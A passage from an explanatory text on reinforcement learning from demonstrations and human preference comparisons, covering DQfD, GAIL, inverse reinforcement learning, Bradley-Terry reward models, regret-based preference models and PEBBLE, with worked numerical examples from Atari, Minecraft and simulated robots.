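Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.3, moving left 2.0 and moving right 2.5. After adding the margin, the values are 2.3, 2.8 and 3.3, so the loss is 3.3 − 2.3 = 1.0. Training raises the value of jumping and lowers that of moving right. If jumping reaches 3.0 and moving right falls to 2.1, while moving left stays at 2.0, jumping leads both by at least 0.8 and the loss is 0.

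The large-margin loss makes the agent imitate the person, but it only ranks the actions within each situation. Pre-training therefore combines it with value learning, which makes the values in successive situations consistent with the rewards in between. The value updates look ahead either one step or ten, and the ten-step version spreads the effect of a reward to earlier situations faster. A further term keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, in which the agent memorises the demonstrations without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

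The agent then starts to play, taking a random action only one time in a hundred. It adds its own steps to its store of past experience, the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the agent's own oldest steps, while the demonstrations stay permanently. A bonus makes the agent sample the demonstrations more often, and the large-margin loss still applies only to them.

One person provided the demonstrations, playing each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times. The recordings contain 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game, or about 6 to 84 minutes of play at fifteen actions a second. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a pure clone and with the same kind of value-based agent trained without demonstrations. The scores below are averages over each method's best stretch of three million steps.

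| Game | Demonstrator's best | Clone only | No demonstrations | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |
| Enduro | 803 | 135 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 0 | −20.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |

The clone scored no better than a random agent at Pong. Across all 42 games, no clone's average score matched the demonstrator's best, and DQfD beat the clone in 39. DQfD also beat the demonstrator's best score in 14 games.

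Demonstrations helped most clearly early in training. During the first million steps, DQfD outscored the agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. When the two are compared by their best stretch in each game, though, the agent without demonstrations is ahead in 22 games, sometimes by very little. Demonstrations made a lasting difference mainly in games where exploration is hard, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Hero. Even in those games, they didn't always bring the agent close to human play. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD stayed well below the human demonstrator, who scored at least 32,300 in every recorded game.

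All these agents used the game's own score as the reward, though DQfD compressed it so that a gain of 25,000 points wouldn't swamp one of 10. DQfD shows how demonstrations help with exploration, but it still needs a reward. Ibarz and colleagues later kept its pre-training and replaced the score with a learned reward model.

### From stacking blocks to Minecraft

Robots gain even more from a good start, because their sparse rewards often depend on a long sequence of delicate movements. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack six blocks. One block starts in position, so the arm has to pick up and place the other five within 250 time steps. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations but discarded more than half, in which they had knocked the tower over while releasing a block. They also dropped a block in some of the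 demonstrations they kept. The agent still learned to stack all six blocks by combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

The method could tolerate poor demonstrations because it applied the cloning loss only where the agent estimated that the demonstrator's action had a higher value than the policy's own choice.

OpenAI directly compared random and cloned starting weights in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools. There are many online videos of people playing it, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. For *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while a program logged their keys and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer the player's action from the frames before and after it. They then used the network to label about 70,000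 hours of online video with actions, and trained a policy to play by cloning the labelled actions.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes. They rewarded agents for the items needed along the way. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. With the same algorithm and rewards, an agent that started from cloned weights made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. That success rate of one in forty is low, but it would also be plenty to learn from in the corridor.

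Robot developers now clone on a much larger scale than in these experiments, which are several years old, and they usually start from a network already trained on images and text. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first general policy in 2024. In November 2025, it reported adding two stages. In the first, operators took over when a robot was going wrong, which gave it corrections for its own mistakes, much as DAgger does. In the second, the robot improved by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Macuglia and colleagues also start with a cloned policy but refine it with comparisons, so nobody has to write a reward. They have tested this only in simulation, where it did better than cloning or comparisons alone.

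### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

A clone learns that the robot turned left at the table without learning what the turn was for. If someone moves the table, the copied action may be useless. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal instead. In the usual procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the agent begins with a random policy and collects experience. The algorithm then looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour scores higher than the agent's, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a new policy on that reward. These two steps repeat until the agent behaves much like the demonstrator.

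People make mistakes, so a method that assumes perfect behaviour can infer strange rewards. Many methods instead use a Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator is more likely to choose better trajectories but doesn't always choose the best:

P(τ) = exp(β · G(τ)) / Σ exp(β · G(τ′))

G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and the sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably the person picks the one with the highest return. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

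The charging robot from the first section had a four-step route with a return of 0.66 and a ten-step route with a return of 0.35. If these are the only options and β is 1, the model predicts that a demonstrator will take the short route 58% of the time. If β is 10, the figure is 96%. To infer a reward, the algorithm works backwards from the recorded trajectories, looking for the reward that would make them most probable.

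The Boltzmann model partly solves Ng and Russell's problem of the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Under a zero reward, the model predicts that the demonstrator takes each route half the time. If the demonstrator takes the short route in nine out of ten trips, and β is 10, a reward for reaching the charger makes that record about thirty times more probable than a zero reward does.

Behaviour alone also can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same predictions. A more serious ambiguity is that two rewards can agree everywhere the demonstrator went and disagree elsewhere. If the charger always stands against the end wall, a reward for touching the wall fits the demonstrations as well as a reward for charging. The two lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the charger. Demonstrations in varied settings help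 with this ambiguity, but they don't separate what a person wants from what they do out of habit or lack of skill. A demonstrator who always pauses before a doorway may value caution or may be slow with the controls.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. An agent that starts near random behaviour faces the exploration problem again in every round. Starting some attempts from situations along the demonstrated route can reduce the computation. Salimans and Chen did this with an ordinary reward in Montezuma's Revenge, starting their agent near the end of a single recorded game and moving the starting point earlier as it improved.

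Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids the repeated full solutions. It trains the policy alongside a second network, the discriminator D, which tries to tell the agent's steps from the demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues give the objective as

min over π, max over D:  E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π_E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

The first average is over the agent's own steps and the second over the demonstrator's. D is a number between 0 and 1 that should be high for the agent's steps and low for the demonstrator's. H is the policy's entropy, and λ sets how strongly the method favours varied behaviour. Training alternates between the two networks.

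The discriminator in effect supplies a reward of −log D. A step that is very likely the agent's (D = 0.9) earns about 0.11, while one that looks more like the demonstrator's (D = 0.2) earns about 1.61. The agent therefore earns more by returning to behaviour like the demonstrator's after drifting from it, an incentive that a plain clone lacks. As the imitation becomes perfect, D approaches 0.5 everywhere and the reward becomes the same for every step. GAIL therefore produces a policy but, unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, no lasting description of the goal that another agent could use. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it also requires the agent to act in the environment during training, which may be slow or dangerous for a physical robot.

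### Limits, and what can be done about them

Skilled demonstrators are expensive, and even people who know the task may produce much unusable data, as the block-stacking researchers' discarded recordings show. In Atari, though, an hour or so of play was often enough to give an agent a large head start. Where recordings of people already exist, as in Minecraft, labelling them automatically can make a small amount of paid work go further. Most household robots have no comparable supply of videos from their own viewpoint.

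Some bodies are too difficult for people to control at all. The hiker with cameras could demonstrate how to follow a trail without flying, because walking and flying along a trail require similar decisions about direction. No such substitute exists for coordinating the legs of a machine quite unlike any animal. A planning program can sometimes provide the demonstrations instead, as in Super Mario Bros., but someone has to give it an accurate model of the task and a definition of success.

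The demonstrator's skill also limits an agent that learns only by imitation. Ibarz and colleagues argue that such an agent can't significantly exceed human performance, because it is trained to match the person's behaviour rather than to achieve a result. DQfD outperformed its demonstrator in a third of the games because it also learned from the score. Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle outperform the demonstrator without a score, if it correctly infers a goal that the person pursued clumsily. In practice, it is often impossible to distinguish the person's mistakes from their intentions using demonstrations alone.

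Finally, an agent may forget what it copied once it begins learning from reward. In Minecraft, the cloned policy was trained on demonstrations that included people smelting iron in a furnace, but an agent has to gather wood and stone before smelting can bring any reward. By the time it has the materials, training on the earlier tasks may have overwritten the skill. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for moving too far from the cloned policy's action probabilities.

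DQfD counters forgetting by continuing to train on the demonstrations. Hester and colleagues compared it with a method that fills the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and lets new experience overwrite them. That method did worse in both games they tested, but it also lacked DQfD's pre-training and large-margin loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. In the hardest games, DQfD sampled the demonstrations more often as training went on, because they became more useful when the agent reached new screens.

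Keeping old demonstrations might also hold an agent back once it plays better than the demonstrator. That could explain why DQfD scored lower than the agent without demonstrations in Enduro, where the demonstrator's best score was only 803. But poor demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because DQfD also scored lower in Asterix, with 5,493 points against 7,566, even though the demonstrator had scored up to 18,100.

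## Pairwise comparisons: a reward learned from judgements

A comparison does not give the agent an example to copy, so the learning algorithm has to infer a reward from many judgements. Much of the later work on robots and games builds on the procedure that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

### Three processes at once

The procedure consists of three processes that run side by side:

- The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
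- A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses between them.
- Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

None of them waits for the others. The agent keeps practising on the current reward model while the person is thinking or away, and switches to the new weights when they arrive. The drawback is that answers can arrive unevenly. The learning curve for Hopper, for example, is irregular because one contractor strayed from the usual schedule.

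The contractors worked from a short guide to each task, which asked them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. For Hopper, clips were judged first on movement to the right and then, if tied, on height. For the Atari games, the contractors had to play for five minutes before judging. They were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so a clip that began after the agent had died counted as average play.

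The program stores each answer as two weights, μ₁ and μ₂. If the person prefers the first clip, the weights are 1 and 0. If the person calls a tie, both weights are 0.5, which trains the reward model to give the two clips similar total rewards. If the person answers "can't tell", the program discards the pair.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear twice and others not at all. Each network's training excludes about 37% of the data, which is used to check for overfitting. The program rescales each network's output separately and averages the three.

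The ensemble also helps choose which pairs the person compares. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the person's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the pair goes to the person, but if all three give it 70%, the pair probably doesn't.

The averaged reward then needs a fixed scale, because comparisons alone don't provide one that suits the learning algorithm. The program shifts the rewards to a mean of zero and scales them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Without this step, the same entropy bonus could outweigh the reward in one run and have little effect in the next.

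Questions come fastest at the start. For the robots, the rate after T frames is proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it halves after two million frames and falls to a quarter after six million. The Atari schedule is similar but slower. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model early on, but they also had to keep some questions for the new situations that an improving agent reaches.

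### From answers to a reward

To fit the reward model, the program needs a rule that links rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

which depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂. The Elo ratings of chess players work the same way, with the gap between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other. The sums aren't discounted, so a good moment counts the same wherever in the clip it falls.

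Training adjusts the networks to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the recorded answers:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ · log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ · log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 in one clip and 0.2 in the other. The model gives the first clip a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731, of being preferred. If the person agrees, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313, and training narrows the gap or reverses it. If the person judges the clips equal, the loss is 0.813, the average of the two, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.693 if the predicted totals were equal.

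One answer can't show which moment in a clip was good, because the formula uses only the clip's total reward. In Atari, an answer raises or lowers the total for all 25 steps together. The network needs many comparisons to learn what the preferred clips have in common, such as a ball passing the opponent's paddle.

People also press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

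0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

The adjustment makes little difference here, but it matters when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. If the totals differ by 10 and the contractor chooses the wrong option by mistake, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but at most about 3 with the adjustment, so a single mistake can distort the reward much less.

With several hundred human answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the Ant robot, human answers worked better than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. Results on Atari were more uneven. With human answers, the agent never learned to finish the first level of Q*bert, where short clips can be hard to follow.

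### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The synthetic oracle answered the questions in these tests, so the results concern the learning algorithm and not the human judges.

Clips were much more useful than single frames. On the robot tasks, where the clips last 1.5 seconds, an agent trained on single frames would have needed considerably more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge. Contractors needed some time to understand a scene, however short the clip, and beyond a certain length their judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

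Choosing questions by the ensemble's disagreement was less clearly useful, and on some tasks random questions worked better. The three networks may disagree about a pair because it is unusual, even if the answer would do little to help the agent. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and say a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be.

The most striking failures came when the oracle answered questions only at the start. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that none of the early clips contain, and the reward model has to extrapolate their value. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because a random Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips contained many examples of losing a point and very few of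 winning one. New questions during the volleys would have let the oracle prefer clips in which the agent scored. Ibarz and colleagues later saw similar failures in other Atari games when they froze the reward model.

### Would scores work better?

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores, although a score such as "8 out of 10" seems to offer more information, since it shows how good a clip is as well as which clip is better. One reason was that they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They describe this as their experience and give no measurements.

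Their other reason comes from a further test in which the oracle gave each clip's exact total reward and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons did much better than these perfect scores. The researchers attribute this to rewards varying greatly in size, which makes the numbers hard to predict, whereas learning from comparisons only requires getting the order right. In Atari, where they cut every reward down to −1, 0 or 1, neither method was consistently ahead. The test therefore shows a weakness in one way of learning from scores, but it can't show whether people score badly, because the oracle provided the scores.

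*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence about people. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, scoring every step on a slider from −50 to 50. On the first two attempts, the dog took a bad route for some participants, a mediocre route for others and the best route for the rest. On the third attempt, it took the mediocre route for everyone.

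The first step of that attempt was identical for everyone, yet its average score was +9.8 after the bad routes, −18.3 after the mediocre ones and −10.8 after the best ones. People were scoring the dog's progress as much as the step itself. This was one small task, and the participants already knew how good their dog was, but the result suggests a problem for a reward model trained on scores, because people may praise a behaviour early in training and reprimand the same behaviour later, as the agent improves. In a comparison, the person judges both clips at the same time, so a change in standards should affect them about equally and largely cancel out.

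TAMER, an early method in which people rate an agent's moves, runs into this problem. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes TAMER's model of the trainer as a fixed function that scores each action in each situation −1, 0 or +1. In practice, trainers can press a reward button repeatedly to give a stronger signal. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still and they rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving.

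Their own method, COACH, treats the score as a comment on the agent's current behaviour. It changes the weights by

α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the person's feedback. This is the policy-gradient update described earlier, with f in place of G − b, so any positive score makes the action more likely. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. An agent that usually takes the worst action deserves praise for trying the middle one, since 2 − 1 = +1. Once it usually takes the best action, the middle one deserves a reprimand, since 2 − 3 = −1. The participants' scores for the dog follow much the same pattern.

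Using COACH, a trainer taught the robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, though the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and the robot learned from hand-designed image features. Scores can therefore work well with the right algorithm. But COACH learns only while the person is giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues consider infeasible for Atari. A version of TAMER with a deep network learns some tasks from screen images in short sessions, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

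*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a more recent method that keeps the ratings but ignores their exact size. A person sorts single trajectories into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, the program draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and reduces the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. With ratings, a person can also show that two clips are both poor, rather than only that they are equal, as in a comparison.

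Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against three comparison methods and an older rating method on six simulated robot tasks, giving each method the same number of labels. R4 reached significantly higher final returns than all four other methods on four tasks and learned significantly faster than all of them on three. Each comparison also requires watching two clips, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to provide the labels for the comparison methods.

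This undermines the idea that comparisons are always the better choice, but the labels came from the true reward, so the rating standards never changed. R4 also did well in an experiment with eight people, with results only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. But the participants rated a fixed set of recordings, so no improving agent could shift their standards, and R4 was compared only with the older rating method. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, which suggests that one person's "good" may not match another's. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by White and colleagues in which people found rating less demanding than comparing.

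Comparisons therefore seem safest when many people judge an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. If the set of recordings is fixed, rating them may well be a better use of a person's time.

### The missing zero and the size of the gaps

Comparisons cannot determine some properties of the reward, no matter how many people answer. For example, the reward's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted answer unchanged.

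Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but not if the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charger, with no discounting. A four-step route earns −4 and a ten-step route −10. Adding 2 to every step changes these totals to +4 and +10, so the longer route now scores higher, and never arriving scores highest. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish the two rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. They think it may partly explain why researchers often fix the length of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

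The sizes of the gaps between clips' rewards are harder to recover than the order of the rewards. The Bradley-Terry model infers size from how inconsistently people choose. If people choose one clip over another 73% of the time, the gap is about 1, and if they choose it 88% of the time, the gap is about 2. If they always choose it, the gap could be any sufficiently large number.

Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. Yet a judge who compares the outcomes without error gives the same answers in both cases, because winning the prize is better than earning 0, which is better than losing 10. Even with Bradley-Terry errors, a judge would prefer 0 to the prize only about 17 times in a million when the prize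 is 11 and 123 times in a million when it is 9, so no realistic number of answers would reveal the difference.

People's preferences may not fit a single scale. Suppose they prefer clip A to clip B because the robot is faster, B to C because it is neater, and C to A because it is safer, each time by 70% to 30%. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

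The learned reward therefore depends on which pairs people compared. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the clips equal scores. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two comparisons perfectly and predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, when in fact 70% would choose C.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify two properties of the data that affect how quickly a model learns the scores. These are the margin, meaning how clearly people prefer the better item, and how well the comparisons connect the items. If people compared early clips only with early ones and late clips only with late ones, their answers wouldn't directly show how much the agent had improved. The network would have to infer that from what the clips have in common.

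### Which feature did the person like?

Suppose a robot has to pick up the larger of two boxes, and in every pair of clips the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model that has learned "red is good" predicts every judgement correctly, but it fails when the large box is blue.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated cubes. A standard reward model picked the preferred trajectory in 98% of new pairs with the familiar colours. When they swapped the colours, it was right in 54%, little better than guessing. When the model was given camera images instead of measurements of the scene, its accuracy after the swap was 17%, so it mostly chose the wrong cube.

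To address this, they attach a reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method splits the reward model's representation of each trajectory into a part that points along that vector and a part that doesn't. Training then requires the first part to account for the preference and, in one version, keeps the reward from the second part equal across the two trajectories. This makes it harder for the reward model to fit the preference using colour, which is unrelated to the stated reason.

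With reasons, accuracy after the colour swap rose to 82%. That model had also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue. A model trained on both tasks without reasons, which is a fairer comparison, reached 60%. When only a quarter of the answers came with reasons, accuracy was still 78%. However, a program generated all the reasons, and they always named the correct feature. People might give vague reasons, or reasons that weren't the real basis for their choice. If the designers suspect a particular confusion, it may be simpler to add some clips with a large blue box.

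A person may also have conflicting reasons for preferring one attempt over another. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put toast on a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A person asked which attempt is better overall has to weigh hygiene against success, and the recorded answer doesn't show how they did it.

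Torne and colleagues instead let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two whole attempts on each. A single reward model takes the criterion's name as an extra input and learns from every answer with the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then receives a separate score for each criterion, so a user can ask for more speed or more care without retraining it. For the toast task, people gave more than 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 criterion names. They needed less time per answer because they watched each pair once and answered several questions about it.

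On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. Some of this advantage could come from having more answers per pair. In a simulated task of putting objects into containers, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 73% for overall preferences on the same number of pairs and 79% for the same number of answers. Both differences are within the range of error. In another simulated task, where the robot had to place a nut on the correct peg quickly, the method did far better even with the same number of answers. It had seen fast demonstrations on the wrong peg and only slow ones on the correct peg, and it combined the speed of the first with the peg choice of the second.

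### Do people add up rewards at all?

All these methods assume that a person prefers the clip with more reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They imagine two clips of a car heading for a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes with a scrape. The standard model favours the first clip because it contains no penalty, while the second contains a small one. Most people would probably favour the second.

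They propose that people judge regret, or how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done. If chance plays no part in the outcome, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [ R + V(end) ]

R is the reward in the clip, and V is the total reward the best possible behaviour would collect from a given situation onwards. Suppose the robot is four steps from its charger in a long corridor, each step costs 1 point, and a clip lasts two steps. If the robot moves towards the charger, its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. If it moves away, its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The summed reward is −2 either way, so the standard model predicts an even split between the two clips. The regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the charger.

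People and the synthetic oracle differ in the same way when a player walks towards a key. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret would identify the best behaviour, even where answers based on summed reward would not. They asked online workers to make comparisons in a simple delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted the workers' answers better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

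This model takes more computation, though, because the learning algorithm has to estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward it considers, rather than just add up the rewards in a clip. The model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which a novice at a strange game may not. And people may judge differently if asked to. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events in the clip, which may have pushed them towards adding up rewards.

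If people judge regret while the program assumes they judge summed reward, the reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the corridor, a step towards the charger has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. An agent that maximises these numbers still goes to the charger, so the mistake can be harmless. But the zero point remains arbitrary. If the reward model adds 2 to every step, pacing back and forth earns an average of 1 point per step for as long as the episode lasts, and the robot does better by never reaching the charger.

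## Getting useful answers while the agent is still near random

The first clips that people compare come from a policy with random weights. When both clips show a simulated robot lying on the floor and twitching, a person asked which is closer to walking will guess or call a tie. This is a cold-start problem, because the agent needs good answers to improve but people can't give them until it has improved.

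### What one answer is worth

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how little such answers tell the reward model. Suppose the reward depends on one feature, such as how far the robot moves forward, multiplied by an unknown weight w. If the feature totals of two clips differ by d, the person prefers the clip with the higher total with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wd)). Statisticians measure how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number by its Fisher information, which here is

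I = p(1 − p) · d²

After n answers of this kind, the typical error in the estimate of w is about 1/√(nI). The factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. For similar clips it stays close to 1/4, so the information depends almost entirely on d².

Suppose the true weight w is 1. If two clips differ by 1, p is 0.73 and the information is 0.197, so estimating w with a typical error of 0.2 takes about 127 answers. If the clips differ by only 0.1, p is 0.525 and the information is 0.0025, so the same precision takes about 10,000 answers, or 79 times as many. This ratio approaches 100 as both differences shrink in proportion.

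Very different clips also give little information about the size of the weight. With a difference of 10, the answer is almost certain in advance and the information is only 0.0045. The most informative difference is about 2.4, where the person picks the better clip 92% of the time. But before the reward model is trained, even the sign of w may be unknown, and a single obvious pair can settle that.

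When there are several features, an answer gives information only about the features that differ between the clips. If the robot never stands up in any clip, the difference d is 0 for standing, and no number of answers will show that people want it to stand. A cold start therefore wastes answers on small differences and leaves some behaviour out of the comparisons.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, tested how well people can compare similar clips. The researchers themselves compared pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, answering 60 questions for each size of difference in the true return. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks well, so newcomers would probably make more mistakes.

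### PEBBLE: exploring before asking

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, begin training with an exploration phase, in which the agent's reward has nothing to do with the task:

reward = log ‖ s − s_k ‖

The reward is the log of the distance between s, the agent's current state, and s_k, the k-th nearest of all the states it has stored. Each state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. The agent therefore gets more reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Suppose it has visited positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a line, and k is 3. Moving to 0.15 gives a reward of log 0.15, or −1.90, while moving to 2 gives log 1.9, or 0.64. Maximising this reward roughly maximises the entropy of the visited states, meaning that the agent spreads its time over as many different states as it can.

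Exploration lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes. After that, PEBBLE repeats four steps:

1. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience, and the teacher compares them. In two of the walking and running tasks, it asked up to 140 questions every 20,000 steps.
2. The three networks of the reward model train on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. The program recalculates the reward of every stored step with the new reward model.
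4. The agent acts and trains on its stored steps until the next round of questions.

Recalculating the rewards, or relabelling, makes it possible to use SAC, a learning algorithm that trains on each stored step many times. Suppose the reward model at first gives a crouching posture a reward of 0.4 and, after more answers, −0.3. Without relabelling, SAC would keep training on old steps labelled 0.4. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, but these need much more practice. Relabelling also allows the 10,000 exploration steps that supplied the first clips to be reused as training data for the task.

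Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots (a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker), with a synthetic oracle answering the questions. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. As a baseline, they rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues around PPO and called it Preference PPO. It didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its results on the two walkers, which suggests that exploration helps other methods too.

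In tests on the four-legged walker, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster still and raised the final result. So part of PEBBLE's advantage over earlier methods comes from reusing experience and would exist even without a cold start.

PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a robot arm from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks such as opening doors and drawers. These tasks needed more feedback, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 answers on four of them and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two. That is too many answers for a person to supply, though an oracle can do it easily.

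Human teachers used far fewer answers to teach simpler behaviours. They used 50 to teach Hopper to do a backflip and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They used another 200 to teach the two-legged walker to use both legs, whereas an agent trained on the standard programmed reward had earned the maximum score by walking on one. No behaviour took more than an hour of a person's time. However, the teachers were PEBBLE's inventors, and nobody measured how many answers an outsider would need.

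### Which pairs to show

The program can also try to pick more useful pairs from what the agent has already done. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which their three reward networks disagreed. Lee and colleagues added an entropy-based rule that chooses pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50.

Both rules beat random choice on the four-legged walker. On the cheetah and the two-legged walker they made no difference, and on two of the easier robot-arm tasks they made very little. In a later method, UBP2, choosing by entropy had an average success rate of only 0.1% on a door-opening task.

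The information formula suggests why the entropy rule can fail. The rule favours pairs with a large p(1 − p) but doesn't account for d². The predicted answer is close to 50:50 both for two nearly identical clips and for two very different clips that the reward model happens to rate equally. The rule can't distinguish these pairs, although only the second is worth asking a person about.

Choosing by disagreement has a similar weakness, because errors of the same size make the networks' predictions vary much more when the two clips are equally good. Suppose three networks' estimates of the gap between two clips are off by −1, 0 and +1. If the true gap is 0, they give the first clip a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of winning. If the true gap is 4, they give it 95%, 98% and 99%. Mu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally if the networks' errors are independent and equally large for every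 clip.

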